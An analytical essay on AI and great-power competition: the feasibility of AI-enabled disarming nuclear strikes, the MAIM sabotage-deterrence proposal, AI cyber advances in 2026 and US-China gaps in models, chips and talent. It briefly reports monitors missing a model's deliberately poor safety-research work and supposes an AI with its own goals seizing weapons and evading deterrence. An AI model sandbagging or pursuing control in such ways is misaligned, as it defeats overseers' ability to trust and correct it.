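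### What a disarming strike would require

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make one possible by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to do all of the following:

- find and destroy every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, along with the missiles in fixed silos, within minutes
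- stop the enemy from launching its missiles when it detects the attack, or from ordering retaliation afterwards
- intercept any missiles that survive
- be confident in advance that all of this will work the first time.

Even a very successful attack might leave enough weapons to deter it. Suppose a country has 300 warheads. The table shows how many would reach the attacker on average:

| Warheads destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Reach their targets if defences stop half | Reach their targets if defences stop 90% |
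|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, and each result were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.965% chance per warhead. In practice, warheads would survive in groups. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing a single submarine could be worse than the outcome in the 90% row.

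Strategists disagree about how many warheads must survive a first strike to deter it, because the answer depends on how much loss a government would accept. Most academic specialists think no sane leader would risk losing even a few cities, so an attacker gains little by destroying 90% of an arsenal instead of none of it. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, by reducing the number of warheads that would survive, AI could give the country ahead in AI more bargaining power well before it made a perfect strike possible.

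### Finding hidden weapons

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for surface wakes. Pimpale imagines large constellations of radar satellites, along with satellites that search the sea with lasers. In clear weather, the lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine found.

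Winter-Levy points out that such drones have limited endurance, and that many sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Cold War history gives some support to each side. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic, but never good enough to make a splendid first strike possible. Fearon notes that if the oceans did become transparent, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

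Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and AI is much better suited to finding these. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs of the launchers from military parades could help train a model to recognise them. A launcher that could travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction might be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres if the last sighting is 30 minutes old when a warhead arrives. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres, which far fewer warheads could cover.

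The rival has cheap ways to make its launchers harder to find, and none of them requires AI as good as the leader's. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last seen. Crews can also hang netting over roads, move under cloud, or set out decoy launchers.

### Disabling command systems and intercepting missiles

An attacker could try to block the order to retaliate rather than destroy every weapon. Lalwani says the American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess from outside. It would probably delay retaliation more than prevent it, but a delay could give the attacker time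 to hunt for launchers.

Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to have been destroyed.

Missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this disadvantage. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins a spending contest, but the defender would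 win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000.

That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a few cheap decoys on each missile would restore the rival's advantage. Pimpale's own figures also make a tenfold fall look difficult. Two American rocket companies spend between 31% and 51% of their budgets on producing and launching rockets, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds, and production costs would still have to fall by about 70% to 80% to reach a tenfold cut. Pimpale expects large savings in production too, because some components sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth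 of parts.

Even perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate government might smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leading country before a war.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Some AI results in cryptography are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack on a code is extremely easy to verify, because anyone who is sent the program can see whether it recovers the secret keys. A government cannot test a disarming strike this way, because it could test a sensor or a missile separately but never the whole attack against an enemy trying to deceive it.

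Fearon thinks greater intelligence would not remove this limit. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, and an AI's estimate of success would depend on simulations that nobody could check against a real case. Testing malware on the enemy's real command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty, and stake the country's survival on it.

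The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally impossible even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make military deception more effective and so help nuclear deterrence survive.

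Fearon's argument has an exception. He concedes that he doesn't know what could be done if AI could brainwash or blackmail an enemy's leaders. He thinks such powers are fanciful, and warns that assuming AI can do anything the laws of physics allow gives governments no useful guidance. But his argument covers only the methods people can now foresee, and a much more capable AI might find others.

### How quickly rivals could respond

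Winter-Levy's central question is whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, the leader may have a temporary window in which an attack looks feasible. Rivals could easily see some of the preparations, such as putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit or building a network of underwater sensors. These would take years, which would give rivals time to respond. But better analysis of data that the leader already collects could be nearly invisible, so a rival might not know that its launchers had become easier to find.

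Software alone would not meet most of the other requirements, however. The leader would still need weapons that could reach every target within minutes, and probably missile defences against any weapons that survived. Its armed forces would also have to change their plans and training. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. A government at war can move much faster, but it has more reason than a factory owner to check that a new system works.

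Adaptation has its own dangers. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles have more accidents when they drive faster. A government that fears an enemy could cut its communications might let junior officers launch weapons, or fire as soon as radar indicates an attack. Pimpale adds that a rival may not be able to keep up indefinitely, since each new silo could cost the rival more than the leader spends to counter it.

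Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a large AI lead could give a country much more power over most of the world without overcoming nuclear deterrence, although some non-nuclear states have nuclear-armed allies. Fearon compares the advantage AI would likely give in conventional war to that of drones, which helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that once both sides had AI, it would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must expose themselves crossing open ground.

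Military superiority does not guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. It also did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

### Why fear of a lead might provoke an attack

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may want to attack before that happens. This danger depends on what leaders believe, so it could arise even if a disarming strike will never be possible. Suppose a government considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, and thinks a preventive attack would carry a 20% risk of nuclear war. If it puts the chance of subjugation at 10% and thinks an attack would halve that, waiting looks much safer, with a 10% risk of disaster instead of about 25%. If it puts the chance at 60% and thinks an attack would cut it to 10%, attacking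 looks safer, with a risk of about 30% instead of 60%, even though the rival's real abilities could be the same in both cases.

People playing American officials in a RAND exercise showed a similar pattern. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

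In the same collection as Fearon, RAND's Karl Mueller stresses that a motive is not enough to cause a war. Deterrence must also fail, because leaders have to decide that an attack will probably help them. They might instead plan to copy the leading state's advances, which would usually be much cheaper. Fearon also thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

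Experts disagree about whether faster AI development would reduce or increase this danger. Kreps argues that a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is would be the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely if both governments believe the technology could decide a war.

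### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to stabilise the race by making any attempt at AI dominance vulnerable to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt the model's training and, if that failed, attack data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

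The proposal is attractive partly because states would have a reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whether they feared that its owners would control the system or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage would be relatively easy. They combine it with efforts to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to stay economically competitive.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay by Mazarr, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI program is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no clear threshold at which to attack, because spies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether a training run was about to produce a dangerous system, whereas a nuclear test is hard to miss. And if one side reached superintelligence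 before the attack, it might be able to prevent the attack.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Defenders of MAIM could answer that covert sabotage is far less dangerous than a nuclear strike, and that states may attempt it whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. But because the sabotage is covert, a government may be unable to tell it from an ordinary fault or prove who was responsible.

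Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about them, and make data centres and other infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks instead of relying on winning the race. These measures would be useful whether or not a decisive lead is possible. But Mazarr is confident that they would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps. If AI research kept accelerating steeply, rivals might have too little time to respond between those steps.

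### Two cyber advantages in 2026

A sudden AI advantage is most likely in cyberspace, because new software can be used without first being manufactured. Two events in 2026 partly tested how long such an advantage might last.

In April, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

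The period of exclusive access to this class of model therefore lasted about two months, though outsiders still could not freely use its most dangerous abilities. A model seven months ahead of the trend may also have a smaller lead over some competitors. Developers who kept to the trend would have reached a similar level around November. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become more numerous and complicated in the months ahead. The letter urged organisations to use a "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Seven months is long enough to fix or exploit many flaws, but short compared with the years that an ocean-wide sensor network would take.

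Mythos Preview also found new mathematical attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the model had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published both results because neither affected systems in use.

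The next discovery was more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and worked with it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms, and said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Two days earlier, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) had reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use.

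For a time, two companies and the American government knew something about other countries' security that those countries did not. Outsiders cannot tell how long this lasted, because the companies date their work only to "recent months". The advantage will shrink as organisations change their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish this change over several years and now aim to do so in the first half of 2027, but slower organisations will stay exposed for longer. If the weaknesses allow decryption, a government that recorded old traffic could read it even after the sender had switched to new cryptography.

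Two companies found the same weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. Foreign researchers also know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, just as Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work.

Neither advantage came close to disarming a nuclear power. Broken cryptography could help an attacker read military messages or impersonate a commander, but it would not locate a silent submarine. Fearon suggests that nuclear forces could protect their orders with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If crews use each code once and keep the tables secret, no mathematical discovery will break them. The events also don't show what a more aggressive government would have done, because the companies and the American government chose to warn the public.

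### What depends on AI having its own goals

None of the methods for a disarming strike requires AI with its own goals. A state could use image recognition, cheaper interceptors and better hacking programs as it uses other weapons. The cyber advantages of 2026 came from powerful models whose owners decided who could use them. Even a mistaken belief about a rival's technology could be enough to start a preventive war.

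Aschenbrenner's claim is most plausible if AI becomes much better than people at designing weapons and plans, so that the leader can defeat each countermeasure almost as soon as a rival adopts it. This depends on the AI's ability, but it also makes control more important, because a government that cannot rehearse the attack would have to trust the system's own estimate that it will work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's deliberately poor work on safety research, and a government would have to rule out a similar fault in its attack plan, since one missed submarine could destroy dozens of its cities.

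An AI that pursued its own goals and gained control of a country's weapons might be harder to deter than a human leader. Threats of retaliation work on leaders who want to keep their cities and their power, and an AI might care about neither. It would still need electricity and computers, which a nuclear war could destroy, so the threat might restrain it unless it had secured supplies that the remaining warheads could not reach.

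## How large today's national leads are and how fast they erode

The size of an AI lead partly determines whether it can bring wealth or military power. Different countries lead on different measures. The United States has the best models and most of the world's AI chips, but by one count Chinese organisations employ more of the top researchers. A larger share of people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore than in the United States.

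| Measure | Who leads | Theory that treats it as decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | The United States, by about six or seven months | Dominance doctrine: whoever first builds superintelligence prevails |
| Computing capacity | The United States, with about 7 to 16 times as much as China | Sytsma's model: more hardware lets the leader keep widening its lead |
| Researchers | China by number, though American laboratories attract many of its best | Leading-sector theory: a scientific elite makes the breakthroughs |
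| Adoption | The Emirates and Singapore are near the top, and the United States is 24th | Ding's theory: the country that spreads a technology most widely gains most |

### Model ability

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in late 2026 the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. Chinese developers match each American advance within months, but by then American companies have usually made another.

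The gap can look much smaller when expressed as a percentage. In September, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes this as a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the leading American and Chinese models scored 65 and 47 on another index in November. When models already do well on a test, a better model has little room to score higher. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

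Testers disagree about how far the same model trails the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute judged it comparable to models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The British institute thinks the gap has narrowed since 2025, while CAISI thinks it is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own results suggested. Private tests are harder for developers to prepare for than public ones, but CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China.

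The gap also varies by subject. V4 nearly matched the best American models at mathematics, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind them at hacking. These comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the American lead whenever an American company holds back its best system, as happened with the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

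A lag of six and a half months matters more when the leader is improving faster. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models followed the same trend with that lag, they would manage tasks of about eight hours when the best American models managed tasks of 27 hours. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the American models' horizons would be less than twice as long with the same lag.

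### Computing capacity

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead counts all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, and puts their share at about an eighth of the world total.

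China will find it hard to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from the American company Nvidia. It based the Huawei forecast on estimates of how much memory the company could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's would match 23 million.

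The main bottleneck on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chips matter after training too, because anyone with a copy of a model still needs computing power to run it. If the United States and China had equally good automated AI researchers, the United States could run 7 to 16 times as many as China. If copying erased a country's lead in models, a lead in computing power could therefore restore it.

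China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which some analysts consider a major advantage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that extra power cannot replace missing chips. Cheap electricity does make inefficient chips easier to run.

### Researchers and adoption

About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations. If the trend of the past decade continued, researchers based in China would outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028.

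But many of the best Chinese researchers work in America. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. American laboratories offer more computing power and about eight times the pay. However, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so America may find it harder to replace the researchers it has kept.

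None of these counts tests Ding's theory that a country's advantage depends on having many ordinary engineers. The counts would also matter less if AI took over much of the research, because a country could then do more research by adding chips.

Adoption is the hardest lead to measure. Microsoft estimates that the United States ranked 24th in late 2025 by the share of people who used generative AI. Like the American surveys of workers, this measure doesn't distinguish light users from heavy ones. The United States leads China in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, but they also give many of their models away. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which may help it use AI in factories. None of these figures measures how far AI has changed production in each country, which researchers would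 need to know to test Ding's theory.

### How followers catch up

Some knowledge spreads through published papers. American researchers use papers from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and Chinese researchers learn from American work. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers. For example, the head of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned to China from the United States. Most leading Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which anyone can download and adapt. This helps other countries catch up with both China and the United States.

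The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Many developers use it, including the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of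 a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Such access includes using false credentials and evading a provider's regional restrictions. Under that definition, the offence lies in how a developer gets a model's answers, which the Chinese officials' defence doesn't address.

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. It is less clear how much they gain from it. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan argued to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own.

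80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of computing power should by itself put it about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag. It attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap. But this explanation leaves no role for better training methods, and 80,000 Hours itself credits DeepSeek with a revolutionary way of getting more out of fewer chips. Half the gap is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of distillation's effect.

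American companies are trying to block distillation, which may soon provide better evidence of how much it matters. Ahmed reports that this crackdown and tighter chip controls could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If the gap grew soon after companies blocked access, and chip supplies had not changed, distillation would look more important. The gap could also grow if American companies kept more of their best models private, because Chinese developers can't distil models they can't use.

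### What export controls have done

The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and the memory they need. The controls on production seem to have worked best. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company TSMC can, and Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to last until at least 2030. Feith notes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power.

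Controls on finished chips leak much more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. One likely route, based on trade records, is through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

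Chinese companies have also found legal routes. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. They rent even more computing power abroad, because the rules on selling chips to China don't stop them from using those chips elsewhere. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers there and planned to fly home with it.

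Critics point to the quality of Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks recent Chinese gains raise questions about the controls' usefulness, and an expert quoted by DW says the chip shortage forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. The evidence suggests that the controls have limited the number of chips China can make and use, but have not kept its developers from training models that are only months behind.

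Restrictions might also make China independent sooner, though this is disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells. Its argument gained support in January 2026, when Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry.

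### How governments act on the two views

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He was arguing for a new name for advanced AI, as Sinha (2026) explains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, so the remark need not refer to a system far beyond human ability. Taken literally, though, it expresses the dominance doctrine.

Much of American policy fits the technology view better. It seeks foreign market share, which a government would have less reason to care about if it expected the first superintelligence to decide everything. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote complete packages of American chips, models and applications to other countries. In its January 2026 paper on a second Great Divergence, the White House compares countries' investment, model performance and adoption, and presents technology exports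 as a way to establish American dominance.

China has put more emphasis on diffusion. The State Council's AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025, calls for AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This is close to the policy that Ding's theory implies. But a target for use can reward shallow adoption, and Qian warns that foreign observers often mistake Chinese plans for achievements.

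US and Chinese policies each reflect both views of AI. The United States restricts chips to protect its lead at the frontier while promoting exports, and China subsidises its own chips and models while encouraging wide use.

### Whether exports spread the advantage or create dependence

Selling AI abroad can do both, depending on what the buyer receives:

| What a country gets | What it keeps if the supplier stops |
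|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Only what it has already made or learned with the model |
| Downloaded model weights | The model, but no improved versions |
| Chips | The machines, until they fail or fall too far behind |

An American company that sells access to a closed model keeps the most control. But even these sales somewhat reduce the future lead in exchange for revenue and leverage now, because they are a form of the diffusion that Davidson thought a leader would have to block.

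The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that China is using open weights to make other countries dependent on it. The committee finds that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and compares them to the cheap Huawei telephone equipment that later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without China's permission and may be able to switch models more easily than a telephone company can replace its masts. But the model could still contain hidden flaws, and customers who build their products around one developer's models may come to rely on its updates.

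Free models also make it harder for the United States to profit from its lead. The coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one and can charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of building frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. China may not profit much either. Lea expects a price war to keep its AI industry unprofitable until as late as 2030.

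### Countries without frontier developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects most countries to get the disruption AI brings without much of the benefit. Their firms would pay American companies for AI as a basic input, and those companies would use the revenue and their own best models to move further ahead. If the United States wanted a military base, minerals or territory, it could threaten to withhold AI instead of using force.

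The strength of that threat depends on how good the next-best supplier's AI is. Suppose the best American AI raises a country's output by 10%, and a Chinese model that the country could run itself would raise it by 8%. Losing the American model would then reduce the country's output by about 2%. If the Chinese model raised output by only 3%, the loss would be over 6%. As long as free models trail the frontier by a few months and AI's measured effect on output is small, the United States cannot coerce many countries this way. It would have much more leverage if the gap widened, or if a country could not get enough chips to run the alternative.

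Middle powers could try to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require about three million current-generation Nvidia chips, roughly half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. Rich democracies could afford it, but they would have no clear way to earn the money back, and the United States could block their access to the chips. Leicht thinks they probably won't do it.

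Europe's current plans are smaller than Leicht's project, whose chips alone would cost $120 billion at roughly $40,000 each. In November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans for seven large AI computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion. She also said that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The European Union's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. According to Epoch AI's figures, all countries outside the United States and China have together received about 18% since 2022.

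Leicht would prefer these countries to make themselves hard to replace. They could build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies in return for the same access to new models that American customers get. He would rather they signed these contracts with companies than with Washington, because the companies would then have a reason to lobby against any attempt to cut off their partners. He also wants governments to stop foreign buyers from acquiring the factories and suppliers that AI will make more valuable.

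The United States, too, depends on other countries. It needs ASML's machines, memory chips from South Korea and minerals from China, so a country it threatened might be able to threaten it in return. Most countries lack this protection because they control nothing that the AI industry would struggle to replace.
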